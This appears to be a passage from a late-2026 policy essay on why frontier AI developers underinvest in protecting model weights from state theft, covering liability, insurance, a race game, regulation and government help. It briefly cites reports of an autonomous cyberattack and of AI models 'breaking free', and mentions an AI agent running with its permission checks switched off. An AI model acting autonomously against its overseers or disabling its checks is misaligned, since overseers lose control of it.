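Either strict liability or negligence would make the program worth buying for a wealthy enough company. Under strict liability, a company worth less than about $156 billion would decline it, and under negligence the cutoff is about $106 billion. A young company with a very capable model could easily fall below both cutoffs.

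Before the $300 billion company would buy the program, it would also have to expect victims to win about 63% of such cases under strict liability, or 51% under negligence. Victims seem likely to win far less often when a state stole the model, because they would have to show that a state attacked them, that it used an AI model, that the model was a copy of this developer's, and that the attack would have failed with a model the state could have downloaded. If they had an independent 70% chance of proving each point, they would prove all four 24% of the time.

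Even then, the developer could point out that it was the victim of a crime. American courts have often refused to make one party pay for another's crime, but they are more willing if the crime was foreseeable. After terrorists bombed the World Trade Center's garage in 1993, victims sued the Port Authority, the public agency that owned the building. The agency's own security review had warned of such an attack, and in 2005 a jury found it 68% at fault. New York's highest court threw out the verdict in 2011 because it considered the agency's security decisions immune as acts of government, a defense a private developer wouldn't have.

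A developer that has publicly warned about state theft would struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable, which gives its lawyers a reason to want fewer warnings. But most people harmed with a stolen model would be strangers to the developer, whereas the victims of the 1993 World Trade Center bombing were inside the Port Authority's building. Equifax agreed in 2019 to pay up to $700 million over a theft that the United States later blamed on the Chinese military, but the stolen data belonged to people whose records it held. No court appears to have decided a case about harm from stolen weights, so a developer can't rule out liability, but it has little reason to expect to pay often.

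### What insurers will cover

A company that couldn't pay for a disaster has little reason to insure against one. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who bought full cover for a $100,000 liability would spend 70% of the premium on losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

Insurance can still improve security if insurers can tell how careful a company is, and charge careful companies less or refuse to cover careless ones. Cyber insurers commonly ask whether a company requires a second factor for logging in, for example, and that precaution would probably have stopped Midnight Blizzard's first step into Microsoft. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found that requiring companies to insure tends to reduce risk when insurers can observe their care, but weakens the incentive to be careful when they can't. Insurers can easily check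 for a second factor, but it is much harder to check whether a network would withstand an intelligence service for a year.

Insurers are also wary of attacks by states. After Russia's NotPetya attack in 2017, the drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers, who refused to pay because its policies excluded acts of war. New Jersey courts ruled against the insurers in 2022 and 2023.

In August 2022, Lloyd's of London, a market where many insurers sell cover, told its members to write clearer exclusions for state-backed cyberattacks. The requirement took effect on March 31, 2023, for policies that cover only cyberattacks, unless Lloyd's agrees to an exception, according to Clifford Chance's *Lloyd's cyber war exclusion* (2023). Munich Re, one of the largest cyber insurers, supported the requirement. Lloyd's worried that one attack could hit so many policyholders at once that losses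 would "greatly exceed what the insurance market is able to absorb" (Insurance Journal, *Lloyd's Insurers Must Exclude Catastrophic State-Backed Cyber-Attacks*, 2022). It gave a similar reason when it updated the rules in *State backed cyber attack wordings* (Lloyd's, 2024).

At a minimum, the required exclusion must apply to attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities, according to a presentation by Lloyd's (2022). A quiet theft of weights would do neither at first, so a policy with only the minimum wording might still cover the developer's costs of investigating it. If the thief later used the model to shut down a country's power grid, the exclusion would probably apply, and the policy would not cover the catastrophic loss, which the developer already has too little reason to prevent.

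Insurers and policyholders also have to agree on how to decide whether a state was responsible for an attack. *Lloyd's Bulletin Y5381 Has The Market In A Tizzy* (Today's General Counsel, 2022) reported that some observers expected this to cause more disputes. A developer may never file a claim for stolen weights, because it may not discover the theft.

Insurance for AI mostly covers risks other than the theft of model weights. Since 2025, Armilla has sold policies backed by Lloyd's insurers for AI products that perform badly, such as a chatbot that gives a firm's customers costly wrong answers. Other insurers are pulling back from covering AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy language for American insurers, introduced optional wording that lets them exclude claims over generative AI from general liability policies.

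The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy thought the real figure was much lower. Even $300 million is 0.06% of the average harm in the example. An insurer with so little at stake has no reason to pay for an inspection that could distinguish SL3 from SL4.

### What customers can see and what they would pay for

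Customers might pay more for a model from a secure developer if they could recognize one. In *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), the computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that buyers usually can't tell secure software from insecure software, so they won't pay extra for it. He drew on a 1970 paper by the economist George Akerlof about the market for used cars. Suppose a town has 50 good used cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones, or "lemons", worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers offer about $1,500. Owners of good cars won't sell for that, so only the bad cars are left, and the price falls toward $1,000.

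AI developers have the same problem, because they keep the details of their defenses secret and the best evidence of good security is that nothing happens. A developer that spends $3 billion guarding its weights can tell customers so, but a rival can describe a far weaker system in much the same words.

An independent rating would help buyers tell well-guarded models from poorly guarded ones, but they might not pay much more for the well-guarded ones. Unlike a bad car, a poorly guarded model serves its buyer just as well, because it gives the same answers. Customers care a great deal about whether a developer protects their own data. They have much less reason to care whether it protects its weights, except that a thief could study a stolen copy for weaknesses and use them against the model's customers.

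Banks and governments can demand more than other customers. Banks ask suppliers for long questionnaire responses and independent audit reports, and since January 2025 European law has required financial firms to secure the right to inspect suppliers of their critical technology. American agencies generally need their cloud services to pass a federal assessment based on NIST's catalogue of controls. These demands probably push developers toward good commercial security, but they are mainly meant to protect the buyer's data and keep the service running.

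A developer can often satisfy such a buyer by running a separate copy of the model on a secure network. That protects the buyer's questions and documents, but it does little to prevent theft of the weights if other copies run in ordinary data centers. A buyer that wanted to prevent theft would have to set security conditions for every copy, including those used by other customers and the developer's own researchers.

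The American government has the best reason to insist on protection against state theft, since it would bear much of the harm, but its purchases alone may be too small to make developers comply. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. For Anthropic, that maximum is about one day's revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026, which was about $185 million a day.

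Recruits may have more influence than most customers. Dario Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that responsible practices spread through hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in it. Researchers can judge a developer's security better than customers can, and some of them care about it. But they also have to work under its restrictions, so a candidate who likes the idea of security strong enough to keep out a spy agency may still prefer a company that approves code changes faster.

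### The race as a game

Competition makes security more expensive because a company that slows down to protect its weights can lose sales to one that doesn't. Suppose two companies have equally good models, and each must decide whether to secure its weights before training its next model. Securing them costs $1 billion and takes several months. If only one company does it, that company also loses $4 billion in profit to the other, which releases its next model first.

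A state wants one of the two models and attacks whichever company is less protected, choosing at random if they are equally protected. The attack succeeds if either company has not secured its weights, and has a 10% chance of success if both have. The theft costs the victim $5 billion. The table gives each company's expected gain or loss.

| | B secures | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A secures** | A −$1.25 billion, B −$1.25 billion | A −$5 billion, B −$1 billion |
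| **A races** | A −$1 billion, B −$5 billion | A −$2.5 billion, B −$2.5 billion |

A and B each lose less by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and lose $2.5 billion each, though they would lose half as much if both secured their weights. Racing would still be better for each company, by $0.5 billion, if the state attacked both instead of robbing only one.

If A alone secures its weights, it gives up $5 billion and outsiders still don't benefit, because the state steals B's equally good model.

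The game changes if a theft costs the victim more. At anything between about $5.3 billion and $10 billion, each company prefers to secure its weights if the other does, and to race if the other races. Both outcomes are then stable, and what the companies need is a reason to believe each other. Above $10 billion, each secures its weights regardless. Developers often describe their situation as a race that nobody can leave alone, but that is true only for some values of these numbers, and a large developer could plausibly be in the middle range. There, a credible inspection of both companies might be enough, without any penalty. (A direct agreement between them to slow down could raise antitrust problems.)

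### Weakest links and shared defenses

*System Reliability and Free Riding*, by the economist Hal Varian, distinguishes "weakest link" cases, in which a group's security depends on its least careful member, from "best shot" cases, in which it depends on the most careful. When several developers have similar models, theft is a weakest-link problem, because a state needs to steal only one of the models.

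In Varian's weakest-link model, nobody gains by being more careful than the least careful member, so everyone settles at or below the level of security that suits the member with the least to gain from it relative to its cost. Adding members tends to lower that level, since a newcomer may be even less willing to invest. This is a reason to worry about a frontier with five or six developers, even if the best two have excellent security.

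The model also gives some grounds for optimism. If the members are identical and bear all the losses, the best outcome they can reach by acting separately is also the best for the group. Varian also finds that when one member moves first and the others can see what it does, the group ends up at the highest level its least willing member will accept. That supports Amodei's belief that a leader can pull others up, but it requires visible security, which the market for weights lacks. Varian's group includes everyone harmed by a failure, so his favorable result doesn't apply to thefts that mainly harm outsiders.

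Some defenses are closer to the best-shot case. If one developer persuades a chip maker to build in better memory protection, every company that buys the chip can use it. Other companies could also use a published method of detecting slow theft, and perhaps the results of Anthropic's "moonshot" security research. Free riding is a serious problem for defenses like these. Varian finds that the group member with the highest benefit relative to cost pays for everything, but buys only as much as suits itself, while the others pay nothing. Developers are therefore likely to underfund shared tools, even if they would all use them.

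Varian shows that strict liability generally fails in the weakest-link case, because a company that expects another to compensate it for any failure has no reason to be careful, and one careless company exposes the whole group. A negligence rule works better because each company has to meet a set standard to avoid paying damages. Varian and Shavell both give reasons to prefer negligence, but a court would need to know how much care to require, and there is no recognized standard for weight security yet.

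### Two companies that slowed down anyway

OpenAI has nonetheless slowed down on its own. In August 2026 it paused some work on its Astra model, which delayed the model's wider release (The Straits Times, *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns*, 2026). When the company paused some training on August 18, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime" (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026).

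On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the main purpose was to gain time to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its developer intends. Training was originally scheduled to begin in November and will now begin in January at the earliest.

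Anthropic's delay is the better evidence against the pessimistic view. OpenAI acted weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and its framework required it to respond to Astra's abilities. But Amodei said no incident had prompted Anthropic's decision, and the company had already withdrawn its promise to reach SL4. In the game above, a company with those incentives would have kept training.

The strength of the evidence depends on how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Eli Lifland, 2026) reports that in a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods during the delay, so the next model should be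 better when training starts.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve its successors. Lifland expects that doing this throughout the time AI is taking over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 37 days. In both estimates, the short wait matters more than the six-week delay because it applies to every new model.

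If Lifland's figure is right, Anthropic gets six weeks of extra work on its defenses and loses only two or three days of progress. The delay then looks like a small sacrifice, but it also looks like an excellent trade that other developers could make too. Releasing a model six weeks late could also lose Anthropic customers. If the delay cost it 5% of its revenue for six weeks, the loss would be about $390 million at its third-quarter rate, which is substantial but much less than the $3 billion program in the example.

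Outsiders can't tell how much of Anthropic's pretraining delay was a sacrifice, because the company hasn't published its original schedule. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and needed its chips for the later stages anyway. Another replied that announcing a fake delay would be foolish, because an employee would probably expose it. Both points seem fair.

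Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares had dipped below their $83 offering price the week before, according to Parekh. On the day of the announcement they rose 15.9% to $106.45, ABC News reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's price is poor evidence of why a stock rose, especially one less than two weeks old, but the rise does count against the idea that shareholders will automatically punish a company for slowing down.

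Slowing down would be harder in a closer race. Anthropic made its decision with more than $100 billion in cash and after OpenAI had also slowed down. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead but all of a six-week lead. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from July, 1,386 employees of frontier developers wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

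Six weeks is enough to close old accounts, tighten limits on outgoing data and move some weights to better-protected machines, but not to redesign a chip or build a shielded data center. If a site that could stop a top-priority operation takes three years to prepare, a developer that refused to train until the site was ready would wait 26 times as long as Anthropic has. Anthropic has said that it could implement its ASL-3 safeguards on its own at reasonable cost, but that this may not be true of higher levels.

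Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. An extension would be more convincing evidence than the original six weeks, because the company would be giving up time it had planned to use.

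## What governments and industry could do to raise security

In the invented example, a $3 billion program against state theft reduces a developer's own expected losses by only $2 billion, so the developer turns it down. A government that wanted the program could close the $1 billion gap by fining developers that go without it, or by paying a third of the price. Other problems are that outsiders can't see how secure a developer is, rivals gain when one company slows down, and some defenses need powers only a state has.

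| Failure | Measure | Status in December 2026 | Cost | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the harm falls on outsiders | Legal duty to reach a level of security | No law names a level | Perhaps billions of dollars per developer | Slower research, burden on small firms |
| Nobody can see good security | Disclosure, audits, outside testing | Some disclosure required; assessors at two companies | Mostly staff time and fees | Rewards paperwork |
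| A careful company falls behind | Common minimum for all | Standards in draft | Delay, shared by all | Antitrust law, if rivals agree it themselves |
| Companies lack a state's powers | Vetting, intelligence, government red teams | Mostly proposals | No published estimate | Brings the state inside the company |
| SL5 sites are very expensive | Public research, government-owned sites | Proposal | Tens of billions of dollars | Subsidizes rich companies |

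### Laws in force

European law comes closest to requiring a level of security. The EU's AI Act requires companies to provide adequate cybersecurity for the most advanced general-purpose models and the infrastructure that holds them. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue for breaking this rule. The maximum fine for Anthropic would be about $2 billion at its third-quarter revenue rate. If a developer thought it had a 50% chance of paying such a fine, the program in the example would be just worth buying.

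The requirement for "adequate" security is open to interpretation, but a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, thinks the code may shape expectations of frontier developers worldwide. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, each developer that signs defines its own Security Goal, which specifies the attackers its defenses should stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and "other expected threat actors". A developer that has publicly warned about state theft would struggle to leave states out, but the text sets no minimum for how capable a state attacker the defenses must stop.

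An earlier draft of the Code seems to have been stricter. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote a sample company framework, apparently based on the Code's third draft, with security "meeting at least RAND SL3 security goals". The final Code did not set SL3 as a minimum, and METR (2025) published a new version of the sample after it came out.

The Code's list of measures is more specific than its goal. Developers that sign it keep a register of every stored copy of the weights, encrypt the weights, recheck access rights at least every six months, and screen staff who could read them. They also use confidential computing "as appropriate". On RAND's scale, confidential computing is an SL4 measure, while most of the list is SL2 or SL3. A company can substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives.

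Each developer also has to explain to the EU's AI Office how its defenses meet its security goal and how far they follow guidance such as RAND's. Developers can't redact this report for commercial reasons, so the Office should learn more about weight security than almost anyone else outside the companies. But the Office may not have enough staff to assess what it reads. The experts who led the drafting wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff and hire much faster.

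California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), large developers must describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. They must follow what they publish, but the state sets no minimum level of security. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that developers can redact details to protect trade secrets and cybersecurity. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is a thousandth of the gap in the example.

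A developer in California may not have to report a theft of model weights. Under the definition reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), such a theft is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer would probably not have to report that a state had copied its model and used it for spying.

New York's RAISE Act was stronger when the legislature passed it in 2025. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) describes it as requiring reasonable cybersecurity protections. A court could judge a company's protections against good practice, even if the company had promised less. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that appear to have brought it close to California's law.

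### Federal orders and bills

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, requires nothing of developers. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes a voluntary partnership to find and fix software flaws, in which the government encourages developers to share models before release. The order expressly disclaims any licensing system. Its policy clause mentions protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026).

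The government may be asking for more in private. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures. By mid-October the administration still hadn't released its framework under the order, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), which nonetheless calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Outsiders can't tell whether the arrangement includes strict rules on weights or none.

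The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill that Rep. Jay Obernolte drafted in July, is a more detailed proposal. It would require large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers the security of their nonpublic weights. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for these frameworks, so it might be able to demand a particular security level. Any theft of weights would count as an incident, even if nobody was hurt.

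The bill would also require every large developer to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it was following its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could still pass. For the very largest companies, a licensed organization would also judge whether the framework adequately controlled catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from certain kinds of incident. That test might not cover protection against a state that only wanted the model for spying.

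Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Rep. Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add language on containing AI systems. Congress doesn't appear to have passed it. Any bill not passed by early January 2027 has to start again in the new Congress.

Other bills cover parts of the problem. One would have GAO examine the measures that protect model weights, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Senator Warner's bill, as summarized in PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), would make developers give the NSA their weights at least 21 days before release, with fines starting at $100,000 a day. The minimum fine is about 0.05% of Anthropic's daily revenue. The NSA could study the models, but its copies would give thieves another target, at an agency that has very probably lost its own hacking tools.

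### Anthropic's proposal

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed federal rules for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to maintain a security program "robust to external and insider threats and scaled to the consequences of compromise", describe it publicly in general terms, give an agency the details on request, and test their defenses regularly. They would also have to report any theft of weights within 15 days of discovering it.

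Anthropic cites sophisticated state attackers as a reason for these rules but doesn't propose a security level. It leaves someone else to decide what level the "consequences of compromise" require. For a model that can automate AI research, that level would surely be higher than SL3.

The enforcement section of Anthropic's proposal has a larger gap, because it lists no penalty for poor security itself. Anthropic suggests penalties for failing to evaluate models, publish a framework or report incidents, and for making false statements, so a developer that honestly disclosed weak security might not be penalized. Its conditions for blocking a model concern missing or inadequate evaluations and the danger of models "as deployed", so a company could protect an unreleased model poorly without clearly meeting any of them.

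| Law or proposal | What it requires for weight security | Check or penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Adequate protection; developer chooses its goal | Report to the AI Office; fines up to 3% of revenue |
| California's SB 53 | Disclose practices and follow them | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | As first passed, reasonable protection; now apparently closer to SB 53 | Civil penalties |
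| Executive order of June 2026 | Nothing mandatory | None |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Publish and follow a framework; Commerce could set minimums | Yearly outside audit |
| Anthropic's proposal | A program scaled to the danger, with no stated level | Disclosure, testing, penalties for false statements |

### Giving a standard some force

A law that requires "reasonable" security works better if courts and companies have a standard to consult. In summer 2026, NIST published a draft, SP 800-239, on the computing environment of AI data centers. According to Wiley Rein's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft is voluntary and discusses measures such as confidential computing and human approval of critical operations. NIST left buildings, staff and the supply chain to a related initiative. A state can use any of these three to get around good computer security, so the draft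 can't define SL4 or SL5 on its own.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that works with AI companies, is also preparing a security framework for AI data centers. Bennett Tomlinson of CAISI presented it at NIST's July workshop, but CAISI doesn't appear to have published the text.

Existing security certificates are weak evidence that a developer's model weights are protected. The Foundation for American Innovation compared widely used security standards with the needs of AI training and found that they don't define weights and checkpoints as critical data. Some ordinary monitoring tools also can't keep up with the traffic inside a training cluster. A developer could therefore hold these certificates without anyone having checked whether an employee can copy the model.

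A voluntary standard has more effect if companies must meet it to get something they want. IAPS wants governments to tie one to their purchases and to exports. Federal contracts are small next to the largest developers' revenue, but Wiley Rein points out that NIST's documents tend to spread from contracts into ordinary business practice. Export licenses offer more leverage. The United States could approve shipments of advanced chips to foreign data centers only if those data centers meet the standard. This would cover some of the sites that IAPS considers most vulnerable, but not the weights stored in American data centers.

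Governments could fill some of that gap by approving new data centers faster in exchange for better security. Developers badly want faster approval. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) estimates that 60% of the data center capacity planned for 2027 had stalled by May 2026, and names power supply as the main constraint on construction. Permits are also granted before construction, when shielding is easiest to add. In January 2025, President Biden ordered companies that built AI data centers on federal land to follow security standards covering model weights, but President Trump revoked the order six months later. However, permit conditions for new sites would not protect copies of the weights stored at existing ones.

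### How well the rules for defense contractors work

American companies that hold classified information already follow rules like those a strict law on securing model weights might impose. Before a company can start classified work, the government checks its owners for foreign influence and investigates the employees who need access. The company appoints a security officer, runs an insider threat program and reports suspicious contacts. Government inspectors visit, and a company that fails an inspection badly can lose its clearance and its contracts.

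The US system for clearing defense contractors and their staff has worked only moderately well. GAO reported in 2018 that the Defense Security Service had been unable to review about 60% of cleared contractor sites in 2016. Edward Snowden and Harold Martin, contractors who took classified documents from the NSA, had both passed the vetting.

Contractors' classified networks seem to have resisted hackers better than their unclassified ones. *The Washington Post* reported that Chinese hackers stole 614 gigabytes of data on submarine warfare from a Navy contractor's unclassified network in early 2018. This is weak evidence, because a government is less likely to reveal a theft from a classified network. IAPS also notes that foreign actors frequently breach even high-security government systems.

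Companies that assess their own security may not meet the required standards. For years, defense contractors handling sensitive but unclassified data mostly certified their own compliance with NIST's requirements. In 2019, the Defense Department's inspector general examined a group of them and found that they hadn't consistently put the required controls in place, including multifactor authentication. The department announced a program of outside assessments that year but didn't begin writing it into contracts until November 2025. If AI rules also took six years to develop, many of the models they should protect would be built before the rules took effect.

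A defense contractor also has a customer that wants secrecy and pays for it. Most of an AI developer's customers want a fast, cheap model. Many of the developer's engineers also aren't American citizens, so they couldn't normally get clearances. The contractor rules would suit an isolated SL5 site with a small staff much better than they would a whole AI company.

### Nevo's sprint to SL5

Sella Nevo's proposal, published by the Institute for Progress, is the most complete plan for government help. It would develop the tools for SL5 over two to three years without yet requiring anyone to use them. The government or the companies could then act quickly if a model turned out to need them.

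The White House would coordinate the work. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, would develop ways to rewrite insecure software and prove mathematically that it behaves correctly. The Commerce Department would trace AI chips and their parts from factory to data center. Other agencies would help chip companies adopt government methods of preventing tampering and electronic leaks.

This research is a good candidate for public money because every developer would benefit from it, but each is likely to wait for the others to pay for it.

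The buildings would cost far more, at tens of billions of dollars. Nevo recommends starting with small sites that run models but don't train them. One of these could also protect a model found to be dangerous only after training. Full-scale sites would follow, owned by the government and run with private partners, like the Energy Department's national laboratories. By comparison, the American Security Project estimates that AI data centers need another $2 billion for cyber and physical defenses by 2030, but that estimate is mostly for keeping the data centers running.

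If the government owned the buildings, it could charge rent, which would address the objection that taxpayers were giving rich companies free buildings. But the government would then control the place where the most capable models run. Subsidizing private sites would be cheaper. In the example, a subsidy of just over $1 billion would persuade the company to buy the $3 billion program, though a company negotiating for a subsidy would have a strong incentive to exaggerate how much it needed.

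### Vetting, intelligence and attacks by the government's own hackers

Some of Nevo's other measures would cost much less than a new data center. The American Security Project found no federal requirement for background checks on people with access to AI data centers. Nevo proposes that federal agencies design a screening process, with changes to employment law where necessary. The nuclear industry already screens people this way. Anyone who wants unescorted access to an American nuclear plant must pass a background check that includes FBI criminal records. Such checks would probably catch more people with criminal histories than they would trained spies.

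Nevo also wants the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA to test important AI systems every quarter by attacking them with zero-days, break-ins and employees' credentials. This is the only proposal that would test a developer against an attack close to an OC5 operation, and a developer that failed would struggle to explain away the result with paperwork. But an agency that finds a flaw may want to keep it secret and use it for spying, so the program would need a firm rule that the agency tells the company everything it finds.

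Companies could defend themselves better if they knew what foreign spies were trying. Nevo suggests regular warnings and faster security clearances for key staff, and the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) recommended more sharing of threat information in its November report on Chinese AI models. IAPS also wants companies to report near misses, as well as successful attacks, to the government.

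Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the security of frontier developers is a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. They have a good case, because a theft would mostly harm people outside the company. The government could make security a public decision without running it, by requiring a level of protection and letting each company choose how to reach it.

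### What the embedded assessors can check

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

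There is no public sign that either company has asked these assessors to test whether a state could steal its weights. All four organizations specialize in what models can do, how they behave or how they work inside. They might also notice weak security, such as an AI agent running with its permission checks switched off, but testing the defenses would require specialists in breaking into networks and buildings.

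The assessors also add a small risk. In the earlier example of 200 people with access to the weights, adding six assessors would raise the yearly chance that at least one person is willing to steal them from 18.1% to 18.6%. Anthropic's proposal would require evaluators with sensitive access to meet suitable security standards.

Bank examiners work for the government and have legal powers, whereas a developer can presumably end or narrow a voluntary agreement. Even legal powers don't help much if examiners don't use them in time. The Federal Reserve's own review found that when Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks.

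An assessor of weight security could give a regulator the full findings and publish only the level tested, the date and whether the company passed. That would inform customers and competitors without helping a thief much. A pass would quickly go out of date as the company added data centers and moved its weights, so the assessor would have to keep testing.

### What competitors may agree on

Developers could raise security together without waiting for a law, but antitrust law bars competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Anthropic's Dario Amodei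 had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman thought safety work didn't need to wait for one.

The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Warning one another about a hacking group doesn't restrict anyone's business. American antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to cause problems, and a 2015 law explicitly exempted such sharing from antitrust rules. But the American Security Project notes that the law lapsed in September 2025 and that its temporary extension ran only until September 30, 2026. Renewing it would be one of the least expensive measures available. An October bill would also have NIST write guidance on distillation and bring companies together on cyber defense (Johnson 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

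A common minimum security standard carries more antitrust risk if companies also promise not to train or release models until everyone meets it, because that could deprive customers of better products. Good intentions may not be a sufficient defense. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that competitive bidding endangered public safety, because the law doesn't let competitors decide for themselves that competition is harmful. In November 2026, the US Chamber of Commerce reported in *AI & Antitrust* that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

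Developers can avoid most of this problem if the government sets the minimum security standard. They may lobby for it together, and complying with it wouldn't require an agreement among themselves. A public standard and separate inspections could also give each company in the two-company game the assurance it needs about its rival, without the two communicating.

### Small companies, slower research and state power

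Strict rules would burden a small company more than Anthropic. The Defense Department estimated that a single outside assessment under its new program would cost a small contractor about $100,000, not counting any spending on better security. The EU Code's drafters assumed that its rules would cover only 5 to 15 companies, but warned that the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ training calculations could soon cover hundreds of models.

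A threshold that exempts small companies exempts them even if they have a dangerous model. If training methods keep improving about threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today would take only a tenth as many in about two years. The FRONTIER Act uses 10²⁶ and would let the Commerce Department raise its thresholds but not lower them, so each year it could miss more of the models it should cover. A threshold based on what a model can do would avoid this, though someone would have to test the model first.

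Whether security rules are worth the delay to research depends on how much theft they prevent. Suppose they slow a leading developer by 10% for a year, so that it loses a little over a month of progress. If a state would gain 11 months by stealing an unreleased model, and the rules cut its chance of success from 50% to 10%, they reduce its expected gain by 4.4 months. On those figures the rules look worthwhile. If they cut the chance of theft by only five percentage points, they would reduce the expected gain by about half a month, which is less than the developer loses. A regulator should therefore be more confident that rules will work before requiring SL4 or SL5 than before requiring SL2, because the higher levels disrupt research much more.

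The risk of state control is the hardest objection to answer. A government that can block a company's training until it is satisfied with the company's security can also block training for political reasons, and secret rules make that harder to detect. Anthropic's proposal suggests some protections, such as requiring the agency to go to court, limiting it to listed violations and applying the same standards to every developer. These seem sensible for weight security too, though they would do less to limit a government that owned the data centers.

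### How other countries may see an American regime

American officials may regard a rule that ties chips to security as ordinary caution, but a country that depends on those chips may see it as another way for Washington to cut it off. The American Security Project notes that Middle Eastern countries are already installing systems from Huawei, ZTE and Alibaba. Demanding rules could push a few more countries toward Chinese suppliers, although Huawei can't yet supply nearly as much computing power as Nvidia.

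Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an international agency that would check each country's rules for frontier AI. Only countries that passed could import the most advanced chips. This restriction would be enforceable because many steps in making the chips depend on one to three companies. The United States and its allies would eventually train frontier models together at heavily protected sites. Belfield thinks a joint project could be more legitimate than one run by a single country or large technology companies, but accepts that building these institutions could take years or decades.

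Governments could agree on common standards sooner. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary, and Britain intended it to contribute to a global standard from ETSI, a European standards body. It sets only baseline requirements, so following it wouldn't stop a determined state from stealing model weights. But allied governments may accept stricter rules more readily if they help write them and can send their own inspectors to check whether American companies comply.
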